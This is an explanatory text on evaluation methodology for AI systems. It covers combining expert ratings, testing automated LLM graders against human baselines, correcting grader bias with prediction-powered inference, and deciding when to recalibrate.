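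To score schools of thought separately, an evaluator can follow Jafari and colleagues' advice and ask experts to state their approach before they rate anything. Grouping experts afterwards by their scores is less convincing, because chance will make some experts' scores similar. Each school also needs several experts so that its score doesn't reflect only one person's judgment.

Separate scores are most useful when the evaluator knows where people will use the system. A crisis line can give more weight to experts who share its approach, but the maker of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

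Sometimes location alone determines which standard applies. The conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted include one from Brazil about severe chest pain. A reply by Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. It scored 0.51 on the translated criteria, which still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the criteria adapted for Japan.

### Removing or flagging contested items

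If the evaluator drops every reply on which the five experts weren't unanimous, Y has eight replies left and scores 100%, while X has none left and gets no score.

Dropping contested items can also change what a test measures. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Dropping the contested conversations would leave fewer cases that test whether a chatbot notices missing information. In the psychiatrists' study, dropping contested items would remove many of the replies about suicide and self-harm.

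Removing an item makes sense when it doesn't fit the test. Hisada and colleagues dropped a conversation that asked for an English-to-French translation because they couldn't adapt it meaningfully to Japan. Otherwise, flagging the item is safer. The evaluator can report that X had ten contested replies and Y had two, alongside whichever score the rule gives. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a deployed system should behave more cautiously on topics that divide experts, or pass them to a person.

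### The argument over keeping disagreement

Some researchers think evaluators should stop reducing expert ratings to one label. Lin and colleagues cite Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation, not just mistakes. They also cite 2022 work by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, which found that majority voting can erase important differences between raters. In 2023, Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile similarly called for a "perspectivist" approach that keeps disagreement as information.

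System X's majority score of 100% does not show that two-fifths of the experts' verdicts were rejections. The score would be the same if all five experts had approved every reply. If the same two experts gave all the rejections, the score would leave out their view entirely. Lin and colleagues suggest that automated evaluators should represent several expert views and show where they conflict.

One reply to expert disagreement is that somebody eventually has to decide. A hospital must either release a chatbot or not, even when experts are split, and a patient who asks whether to take a drug needs an answer. Showing patients both views is also a single decision about what the chatbot should do.

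Another reply is that some disagreement isn't worth preserving. A rater who skips half the text hasn't formed a view of it, and an expert who scores the same text differently three months later may not have a settled view. Treating every rating as a perspective could give careless ratings the same weight as considered clinical judgements.

An evaluator who needs a decision has good reason to use a rule, but not to throw away the ratings. The evaluator can store all five verdicts, apply a majority rule for one purpose and report the split as well. Someone with a different purpose can then apply another rule to the same data, which would be impossible if only the majority label were kept.

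The objection about careless ratings is harder to answer, because an evaluator who removes unusual ratings may remove the views that the defenders want to protect. The safest approach is to exclude raters only on evidence that doesn't depend on whether they agree with the majority, such as missing obvious planted errors or submitting scores faster than anyone could read the replies.

Even when every expert's judgment is kept, a small panel gives only a rough estimate of how common each view is in the profession. If three of five randomly chosen doctors approve a reply, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all doctors who would approve it runs from about 15% to 95%.

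### Who should choose the rule, and when

Experts can judge whether a reply is dangerous, but that expertise doesn't tell them whether three approvals out of five are enough. Requiring more approvals blocks more bad replies but also more good ones. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging expert ratings as a policy choice that affects who bears the clinical risk. For example, strict rules about what a chatbot may do could keep some users from relying on it too much but drive away people who have little other support.

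Whoever is accountable for the decision should choose the rule. For a hospital chatbot, that might be the hospital's clinical safety board. It should consult patients and carers, because they will live with the mistakes and may judge the risks differently from doctors. A company that wants to release its own system has an interest in the result, so its product team shouldn't choose the rule alone. The makers of a public benchmark have to choose a rule for their headline score, but they can't foresee every use, so they should publish the individual ratings to let a hospital apply its own rule.

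Whoever has the authority should choose the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, the makers of X could report that their system beat Y by 100% to 80% under one rule, while the makers of Y could report a win by 88% to 60% under another. Both claims would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell whether either company had picked its rule because it suited the decision or because it produced a win.

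Hisada and colleagues set their rule in advance when choosing an automated grader. They specified the main measure, how far a grader could fall behind the best and still count as equally good, and which of the acceptable graders to prefer. A plan for combining expert ratings should be just as specific. It needs to cover:

- how many experts must approve a reply
- what happens to ties and missing ratings
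- who adjudicates, and what they may see
- what counts as a contested item, and whether to drop or flag it
- what evidence would justify excluding a rater

In their guidelines for LLM judges, Chehbouni and colleagues ask evaluators to record how they calculate the final score and why they report it that way. They also ask whether the evaluator reports unaggregated results and whether the criteria changed after trials of the judge.

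An evaluator may still discover that the chosen rule doesn't work, for example if it drops contested replies and every reply by X is contested. The evaluator can then change the rule, but should publish the scores under both versions and explain what prompted the change.

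## Testing an automated grader against experts

Once experts have rated some outputs and the evaluator has a rule for combining their ratings, the evaluator can test whether an automated grader gives similar verdicts. The test has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the expert-rated outputs, and don't look at them while writing the grader's prompt or rubric.
2. Fix the grader's model, prompt and settings, then run it on those outputs.
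3. Calculate how closely its verdicts agree with the experts'.
4. Calculate how closely another person agrees with the same experts on the same outputs.

The outputs set aside for testing a grader should include work from the systems it will score, because a grader tuned on older models can overrate newer ones, as the Remote Labor Index's grader did.

The fourth step gives the **human baseline**, which is how closely a person agrees with the experts when tested the same way as the grader. Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether 70% agreement is poor or as good as the task allows.

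### Giving a person the same comparison

A common mistake is to compare the grader with a pooled label but compare the experts only with one another. Suppose three experts each pass or fail every reply, are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The majority verdict of all three is right 89.6% of the time, because one expert's mistake is usually outvoted.

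Now suppose a grader is right only 75% of the time. It matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.75 × 0.896 + 0.25 × 0.104 = 69.8%

This is higher than 68%, so the grader seems to beat the experts even though it makes more mistakes than any of them. A fourth expert measured the same way would match the majority 73.8% of the time.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 68.0% |
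| Grader with one expert | 65.0% |
| Grader with the majority of three | 69.8% |
| Fourth expert with the majority of three | 73.8% |
| Expert on the panel with the majority, own vote included | 84.0% |

The grader scores lower than the experts in both fair comparisons, 65.0% against 68.0% and 69.8% against 73.8%. The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which an expert's own vote helps decide the majority. This gives the expert an unfair advantage, and even a grader as accurate as the experts would score ten points lower.

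An evaluator without a fourth expert can hold out each panel member in turn and compare that person with the rest. With a panel of three, the remaining two often tie, so it is better to compare individuals with individuals. Small samples are also a problem, since an evaluator would need about 1,700 replies to reliably detect the difference between 69.8% and 73.8%.

### Judges that seem to beat people

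He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this mistake in research on software. They reanalysed three sets of human ratings that earlier studies had used to test LLM judges:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each rated by three people for adequacy, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write when they change code, each rated by six people for how well it says what changed and why
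- 124 pieces of code, each rated for readability by nine computer science students

For each set, they compared the median human score with the scores of the judge that had done best in the original study. They then compared each person's scores with the median of the others. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for five of the nine comparisons.

| What the raters judged | People with one another | Judge with the median | Held-out person with the median of the rest |
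|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Adequacy of summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge scores higher than the people's agreement with one another but lower than the held-out person. The judges fell below the human baseline in all nine comparisons. The gap was small for judgments of why a change was made, and it was not statistically significant for readability.

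Averages over a whole benchmark can hide differences between clear and disputed items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, therefore proposed grouping items by how much the human raters agree. The study by He and colleagues adopted this grouping and added a human baseline within each group. Half of the commit messages were contested on the "why" question, meaning that their six scores spanned at least two points on a five-point scale. On these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human score was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was only 0.40. When one person was held out and compared with the median of the others, agreement was 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to a non-significant 0.06.

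Even that comparison is unfair to the human raters. The researchers labelled items as contested because these raters disagreed on them, so the raters were bound to show low agreement on those items. The judge's scores played no part in the selection. He and colleagues used two controls to measure the effect of selecting items this way.

The first control split the six raters of commit messages into two groups of three. One group's scores determined which messages were contested, and the other group's provided the median and the human baseline. GPT-4's lead averaged only 0.03 across all 20 possible splits.

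The code summaries had too few raters to split, so the second control puts a person in the judge's place. On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline for adequacy by 0.43 in both programming languages. He and colleagues then treated one rater as the judge and let the other two decide which summaries were contested. This human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting items this way can therefore make an ordinary rater look superhuman.

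Selecting items on which everyone agreed has the opposite effect, because the human baseline is then 1.00 by definition and no judge could beat it. When He and colleagues let the other five raters choose the clear commit messages, the held-out person's agreement fell to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both. This weakness is more serious than its results on contested messages, because a wrong verdict on a clear case is harder to defend as a difference of opinion.

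Newer judges were not consistently better. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several verdicts from a smaller model. None beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did better than GPT-4 on what a commit message says has changed (0.54 against 0.41) but worse on why (0.60 against 0.75). One of the combined systems, CodeVisionary, reached 0.52 on readability, above the human baseline of 0.40, but the difference was not significant in the main analysis. The newer models might have done better with prompts selected for them, since they used prompts selected for the older judges.

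### One score that gives clear cases more weight

Evaluators who want to rank many judges need a single number. He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*, on which 0 means no better than random scoring and 1 means as close to individual raters as they are to one another. It uses three average distances for each item: between two people (C), between the judge and a person (D), and between a random score and a person (R). The item's weight, w, is R − C, or zero if that is negative. The score is

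sum of w(R − D) / sum of w(R − C)

Suppose three people score one item 5, 5, 5 and another 4, 4, 3, and the judge gives both a 4. If random scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the distances are:

| Human scores | C | D | R | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The judge's score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1)/(2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. A third item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 would have no weight, because those scores differ from one another more than random scores differ from them.

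On the real data, GPT-4 scored 0.87 for rating how well commit messages explain why a change was made, and GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 for rating the adequacy of Java summaries. The measure is suitable for ranking judges overall but not for decisions about hard cases, because contested messages make up half of the "why" ratings but carry only 17% of the weight.

### The alternative annotator test

A human baseline doesn't say how close to it a grader has to come. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or no. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs. With doctors A, B and C, it works as follows:

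1. Leave out doctor A.
2. For each reply, calculate how closely the grader matches B and C, and how closely A matches them. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of B and C who gave the same verdict.
3. Find the share of replies on which the grader does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a margin, ε, from A's share to allow for the cost of hiring a doctor. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the result.
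5. Repeat with B and then C left out, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Pass the grader if it wins against at least half of the doctors, which here means two of the three.

The test in step 4 uses

t = (A's share − grader's share − ε)/(s/√n)

where n is the number of replies and s is the standard deviation of the difference between A's result and the grader's on each reply. Suppose the two tie on 70 of 100 replies, the grader does better on 12 and A does better on 18. Their shares are 82% and 88%, and s/√n is 0.055. With a margin of 0.1, t is −0.73, which is far from significant. With a margin of 0.2, it is −2.56, and the grader wins even after the correction.

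A grader slightly worse than the doctor therefore passes or fails depending on the margin, so someone has to decide beforehand how much accuracy to give up for the saving. Calderon and colleagues also suggest setting the pass mark higher than half the annotators where mistakes have serious consequences.

Averaging the shares from step 3 across the annotators left out gives a score for comparing graders with one another. This score estimates how often a grader does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. Unlike the number of wins, it distinguishes a narrow win from a large one.

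Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten sets of ratings. Nine of the ten sets had at least one combination of model and prompting method that passed. With so many combinations, a few may have passed by luck, so an evaluator who picks the best of several graders should retest it on fresh outputs.

The original test doesn't suit projects in which different people rate different outputs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it by randomly drawing several human ratings of each output, replacing one with the grader's and recalculating agreement. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall no lower than 0.56. A bootstrap tests whether the increase in disagreement is within this limit.

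Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of ratings. The models passed in 35.3% of 201 model-set pairings, and in 47.3% when each model used the one of five prompting methods that worked best for it. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one task still needs to be tested on others.

### Four comparisons with experts

Published results can seem contradictory because the studies compared different things. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with individual experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These figures can be fairly compared because both measure agreement between one verdict and another. Random choices would score about 56% on this measure, so the experts were about 15 points above chance and the grader about 10. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as within 5% of human agreement, which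 makes the gap sound smaller than it is.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had two experts and three LLM judges decide whether answers to 101 law and finance tasks met the criteria on expert-written checklists. Two judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.603 and 0.605 compared with 0.589. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535. On macro-F1, however, the experts' agreement with each other (0.813) was slightly higher than any judge's agreement with them (0.802 at best). Because the lead depends on the measure, the best judges and the experts are best treated as tied.

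In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an AI system develop research ideas into short reports and had GPT-5.5 choose the better report in each pair. They also recruited 50 people with relevant degrees or expertise to judge ten pairs, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another (58%).

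Ten pairs are too few to establish a lead, and the 95% interval for the judge's figure runs from 54% to 80%. The judge could also get a lead of this size without being more perceptive than the experts. Suppose that in each pair, 70% of experts prefer one report and 30% prefer the other. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, as in the study, while a judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with 70% of them. GPT-5.5 may have led because it usually sided with the majority, as it did on eight of the ten pairs, which would still make it a useful judge of what experts like.

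The results are much worse for written mathematical proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, all written by five AI models. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three-quarters of those the experts had failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers consider the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

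| Study | Grader | Human baseline | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 65.7% | 70.8% | Grader with one expert; one expert with another |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Kappa of 0.603 (o4-mini) | Kappa of 0.589 | Grader with each of two experts; the two experts with each other |
| Artiles and colleagues | 68% | 58% | Grader with one expert; one expert with another |
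| Gonzalez and colleagues | Passed 38.0% of failed proofs (GPT-5.2 Pro) | None | Grader with the settled expert grade |

The last row has no human baseline, so we don't know how many of those faulty proofs a single expert would have passed. An evaluator could find out by having another expert grade a sample. Even without that baseline, Llama 4 Maverick is a poor grader, since a human expert who approved three-quarters of faulty proofs would also be little use.

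### Which people the grader has to match

A human baseline also depends on who the humans are. In RAND's report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared automated graders with three administrative assistants who marked school essays and three research assistants who marked answers about biology. None of the assistants had advanced training in what they were marking. The researchers measured how far both the automated and the human marks were from experts' marks.

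GPT-4.1's average error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Marking 47 essays cost about $0.19 with the model and $300 with an assistant. Dev and colleagues recommend automated graders as a replacement for non-experts. Their evidence supports that recommendation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 marks as well as a teacher or a biologist, because the baseline included neither.

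The report's other main finding is that giving a model the rubric in one plain prompt usually worked as well as or better than more elaborate methods. On HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 9.8% of the scale with the plain prompt. Splitting the rubric into weighted parts raised the error to 23.5%, and having software optimise the prompt raised it to 46.9%. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples used to tune them and failed on real ones, a problem that only a test on separate expert-rated outputs could have revealed.

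### Is matching the human level enough?

There is a fair argument for replacing one expert's rating with a much cheaper automated grader that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. The argument is weaker when the grader replaces a whole panel. In the earlier example, each expert was right 80% of the time, and the majority of three was right 89.6% of the time. A grader as accurate as one expert would be right 80% of the time, and running it three times won't bring it up to the panel's level if it makes the same mistakes each time.

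The agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. Suppose an expert and a grader each match the panel on 900 of 1,000 replies. The expert wrongly passes 50 and wrongly fails 50, so the overall pass rate is correct. The grader wrongly passes 100, which inflates the pass rate by ten percentage points, and scoring more replies won't remove that error.

A judge's overall pass rate can also be close to the experts' even when many of its verdicts are wrong. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs in QEDBench, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. It was wrong about roughly one proof in five, and the two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out in the overall rate. Whether judges were too generous or too harsh also varied by subject. They tended to be too generous in combinatorics,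 where Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were 0.14 too low, and a single correction for leniency would have lowered them further.

Rare, serious mistakes barely affect agreement. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are dangerous. An expert who misses 2 of them and misjudges 48 safe replies is right 95% of the time, and so is a grader that misses all 20 and misjudges 30 safe replies. A random sample of 100 replies would contain only about two dangerous ones, so the evaluator has to add more and report the results for them separately. A grader that catches all 60 dangerous replies in a test could still be missing up to about 5% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

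Finally, a grader can match the human level of agreement overall and still favour one system. GDPval's grader runs on GPT-5, and its agreement with experts fell further below the human baseline on work by OpenAI's more capable models than on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often rate their own answers more highly. Lower agreement alone doesn't show which models the grader favoured, but favouring OpenAI's would distort the comparison the benchmark is meant to make. QEDBench found little such favouritism: judges' scores for models from their own family differed by only −0.014 to +0.033 after adjustment for proof quality and judge strictness.

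Checking for favouritism, like checking for drift, requires expert ratings of every system. Akyürek and colleagues checked their judges on answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used o4-mini to score 20 models. The good agreement on those two is encouraging, but it can't show whether o4-mini's scores were equally fair to the other 18.

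## Combining a few expert ratings with many automated scores

An evaluator can still use an automated grader that is too generous. If experts rate a random sample of the outputs, the evaluator can measure the grader's average error on that sample and subtract it from the grader's average score on all the outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

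### Correcting the grader's average

The method has four steps:

1. Run the grader on every output and average its scores.
2. Choose some of the outputs at random and have experts rate them.
3. For each of those outputs, subtract the grader's score from the experts' score, then average the differences.
4. Add that average to the result of step 1.

As a formula,

corrected score = grader's average on all outputs + average of (expert − grader) on the rated outputs

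Suppose an automated grader passes 72% of a chatbot's 5,000 replies. On a random sample of 200 of them, the grader passes 70% and experts pass 61%. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 9 points higher than the experts', so the corrected pass rate for all 5,000 replies is 72 − 9 = 63%.

The variance of the corrected score has one part for each average:

variance = V(grader)/N + V(expert − grader)/n

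Here N is the number of replies the grader scored and n is the number the experts rated. The formula treats the two sets as separate, but an overlap of 200 in 5,000 makes almost no difference. V(grader) is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202. To find V(expert − grader), suppose that only the grader passed 15% of the 200 replies and only the experts passed 6%. The difference is then 1 or −1 on 21% of them, and its variance is 0.21 − 0.09² = 0.202. The standard error is

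√(0.202/5,000 + 0.202/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The experts' 200 ratings alone would give 61%, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the 5,000 automated scores barely improve on that estimate. The correction does, however, stop the automated scores from being misleading. The grader's uncorrected score of 72% has a 95% interval of 71% to 73%, which looks precise, but the interval for the corrected score is 57% to 69%.

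### Giving the grader less weight

The corrected score can also be written as 61 + (72 − 70). The grader passed slightly fewer of the 200 replies than of the whole 5,000, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average, so the method raises the experts' 61% by two points. But this grader is often wrong, and it makes sense to trust its hint only partly:

weighted score = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on all outputs − its average on the rated ones)

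With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the grader, and with λ = 1 the result is the plain correction. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose λ from the data, so that a poor grader can't make the estimate less precise than the experts' ratings alone. The best value is

λ = covariance of expert and grader/((1 + n/N) × V(grader))

The experts and the grader both passed the same 55% of the 200 replies, so the covariance is 0.55 − 0.61 × 0.70 = 0.123, and λ is 0.123/(1.04 × 0.21) = 0.56. The weighted score is 61 + 0.56 × 2 = 62.1%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Getting the same standard error from expert ratings alone would take about 280 ratings, so the grader saves about 80, worth roughly $7,000 at the $86 that a first review cost in GDPval.

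How far the grader reduces the number of expert ratings needed depends on the correlation between its scores and the experts', which is 0.55 here. However many outputs the grader scores, it can multiply the effective number of expert ratings by at most 1/(1 − correlation²), or about 1.43 in this case.

| Correlation | Most that 200 expert ratings can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 220 |
| 0.55 | 287 |
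| 0.71 | 400 |
| 0.80 | 556 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 |

Percentage agreement is a poor guide to how many expert ratings an automated grader can save. A grader that passes most replies at random will often agree with experts who also pass most of them, but its scores have zero correlation with theirs, so it saves no expert ratings.

### Why a judge often can't save more than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit that matters most for new systems. When a judge is no better than the system it judges, it can at most halve the number of expert ratings needed. The proof has four conditions:

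- Each score is a pass or a fail.
- The experts rate a uniformly random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the system gets right.

Under the first three conditions, no method is more precise than the weighted correction above. The fourth condition keeps the squared correlation at or below 0.5, so the gain is at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

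For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 replies right, and a judge agrees with the experts on 90. The judge's ten mistakes could come from passing every reply, in which case its verdicts carry no information. At best, it catches all ten bad replies and wrongly fails ten good ones, so half of its fails are false alarms. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' is then 0.44, and 200 expert ratings combined with the judge's scores give about as precise an estimate as 360 expert ratings alone.

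The fourth condition is realistic when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If the task is to sort statements into true and false, the judge has to work out the answers itself, so its agreement with the experts equals its own accuracy. A judge less accurate than a new system therefore always meets the condition. But checking whether a reply includes an emergency number is easier than writing a good reply, so the limit may not apply there.

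The limit of two doesn't apply to the worked example either, because the grader agreed with the experts on 79% of replies, while only about 62% of the chatbot's replies passed. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the limit rises to 2/ε. The grader made 21 mistakes for every 39 failures by the chatbot, so the limit here is 3.7. The actual gain was 1.4, so it can be below two even when the limit is higher.

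Their experiments are consistent with the proof. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no always increased the gain on MMLU, but it exceeded two only for models weaker than the judge. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are better, but so are the systems they judge, and the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses.

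### Ways round the limit

One way is to break the second condition by choosing which outputs the experts rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes running the judge on everything, then collecting more human ratings on the kinds of output where human and automated ratings predict each other least well. Suppose the difference between expert and judge scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 on half of the replies and 0.6 on the other half. If experts rate 100 replies from each half, the standard error of the correction is 3.2 points. If they rate 50 from the first half and 150 from the second, it falls to 2.8, and an equal split would need 250 ratings to match that. Because the second half is then overrepresented among the rated replies, the evaluator has to weight the two halves equally when calculating the average.

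*Active testing* uses a model to choose which individual items to label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduced the computation this takes by using a smaller model to choose the items, without first running the system under test. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also aims to evaluate a single model with few labels. The theorem doesn't cover these methods, but they still may not reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two. When Dorner and colleagues tried the correction within separate groups of items, it rarely beat that factor for leading models. An evaluator should plan on a larger reduction only after seeing one in a pilot.

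A second approach models the judge's mistakes instead of subtracting their average, a distinction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examines. In the worked example, the grader passed 90.2% of the replies that the experts passed and 38.5% of those they failed. The estimated pass rate is then

(0.72 − 0.385)/(0.902 − 0.385) = 0.65.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimate. An evaluator may have good reason to think, for example, that the grader passes at most 30% of bad replies. The theorem doesn't account for this information, which could reduce the number of expert ratings needed. But if the assumption is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

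Adding more automated judges is less promising. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the combined verdicts of 32 models with the spread of human answers on three language-reasoning tasks. The panel matched that spread about as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn people would have. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models shared so many errors. The study measured how well a panel reproduces human disagreement, not how many expert ratings it saves, but shared errors also limit how closely a panel's average can track the experts.

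### What the correction can't repair

The correction depends on which replies the experts rate. Suppose the grader scores short replies 3 points too high and long ones 15 points too high, and each kind makes up half of the total. A random sample gives a correction of about 9 points. If the experts are short of time and rate only short replies, the correction is 3 points and the corrected score is 69% instead of 63%. The standard error doesn't reveal this bias because it measures chance variation between random samples. Experts can also bias a random sample by skipping the replies they find hard.

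A correction measured on one system may not suit another. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still overrate or underrate a system by up to 15 percentage points. In one extreme case, the judge ranks systems in exactly the wrong order. The judge marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers, and every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does. A better system's additional correct answers are all on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks them as errors.

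Each system needs its own expert ratings, so small differences between systems are hard to establish. If two chatbots each have a standard error of 2.9 points from separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap between them extends 8 points either way, so a 4-point lead would not be enough to show which is better.

The method also treats the experts' verdicts as correct. If they share a mistake, as the cardiologists of the 1980s did, the corrected score will only estimate their mistaken verdict more precisely. The standard error also leaves out the uncertainty from which experts were chosen. Suppose doctors' pass rates for the same replies vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. If a single doctor rates all 200 replies, the standard error for the profession's verdict is √(2.9² + 8²) = 8.5 points, not 2.9. If three doctors each rate a third of the replies, it is about 5.5. For a small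 panel, adding another doctor may improve the estimate more than any improvement to the grader would.

### When to check again

A correction goes out of date when the grader, the system or the experts' standard changes. An evaluator needs three sets of ratings to tell which of these has changed.

The first is a *frozen set* of stored outputs with expert ratings, which the evaluator runs through the automated grader again to check whether the grader has changed. Suppose a new version of the grader changes 18 of 300 verdicts from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail. Random changes would go in each direction about equally often, but this imbalance is (18 − 4)/√22 = 3.0 standard errors, so the new version is almost certainly more lenient. If the experts had failed most of those 18 outputs, it is also less accurate. The evaluator should keep the frozen set private and never use it to tune the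 grader.

The second set consists of ratings of fresh outputs from each new system. The third consists of repeat ratings, which the evaluator collects by mixing some unmarked old outputs into each rating session and then compares with the original ratings. Some changes are normal, as they were when business experts rescored proposals after three months, so the warning sign is a shift in one direction.

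| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| New grader model, prompt or rubric | Regrade the frozen set, then recalculate every correction |
| New or retrained system | Have experts rate a random sample of its outputs |
| Scores rise along with length or another surface feature | Have experts rate a fresh sample from before and after the rise |
| New professional guidance | Have experts rerate the affected outputs |
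| A new expert joins | Have that person rate old outputs before any new ones |
| New kinds of user or task | Draw a new random sample that includes them |
| No known change | Regrade the frozen set monthly and collect fresh expert ratings quarterly |

The intervals in the last row are a starting point. A company that updates its chatbot weekly needs shorter ones, while a team that benchmarks two models a year can check each time.

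Experts are harder to replace than a grader. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on decisions that European executives face, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that newer models become harder to include as the organisers lose access to the original experts. Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting replacements while some of the original experts can still rate the same outputs.

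### How GDPval-AA changed its scale

The company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which language models compare pieces of work and a program turns the results into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a direct comparison. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so someone has to set one rating as a reference point.

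In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) fixed the rating for human performance at 1000. In the same update, it replaced a single judge with a rotating panel of leading models and raised the limit for agents from 100 to 250 turns per task. Claude Fable 5 then led with 1818. This was 114 points below the 1932 that Doroshenko (2026) had listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* five days earlier, though nothing suggests that the model had become worse.

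Moving the fixed point changes every rating by the same amount, so the gaps between models stay the same. New judges can change those gaps and even the order of the models, and a higher turn limit can change the work being judged. Because these changes happened at once, we can't tell from the two ratings how much each one contributed. Artificial Analysis could have separated the effects by having the new panel judge stored work from the old version and having the old judge compare work done under the two turn limits. Publishing both sets of ratings for a few models would also have helped readers convert old scores.

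The scale kept moving after June, as the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows.

| 2026 | Change to GDPval-AA |
|---|---|
| January to June | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview takes over as judge from Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| June | Three judges, more turns, new software for the agents, human work at 1000 |
| September | New versions of all three judges |
| September to October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600, and a new statistical model that allows for differences between judges |
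| October | Removal from the company's main index |

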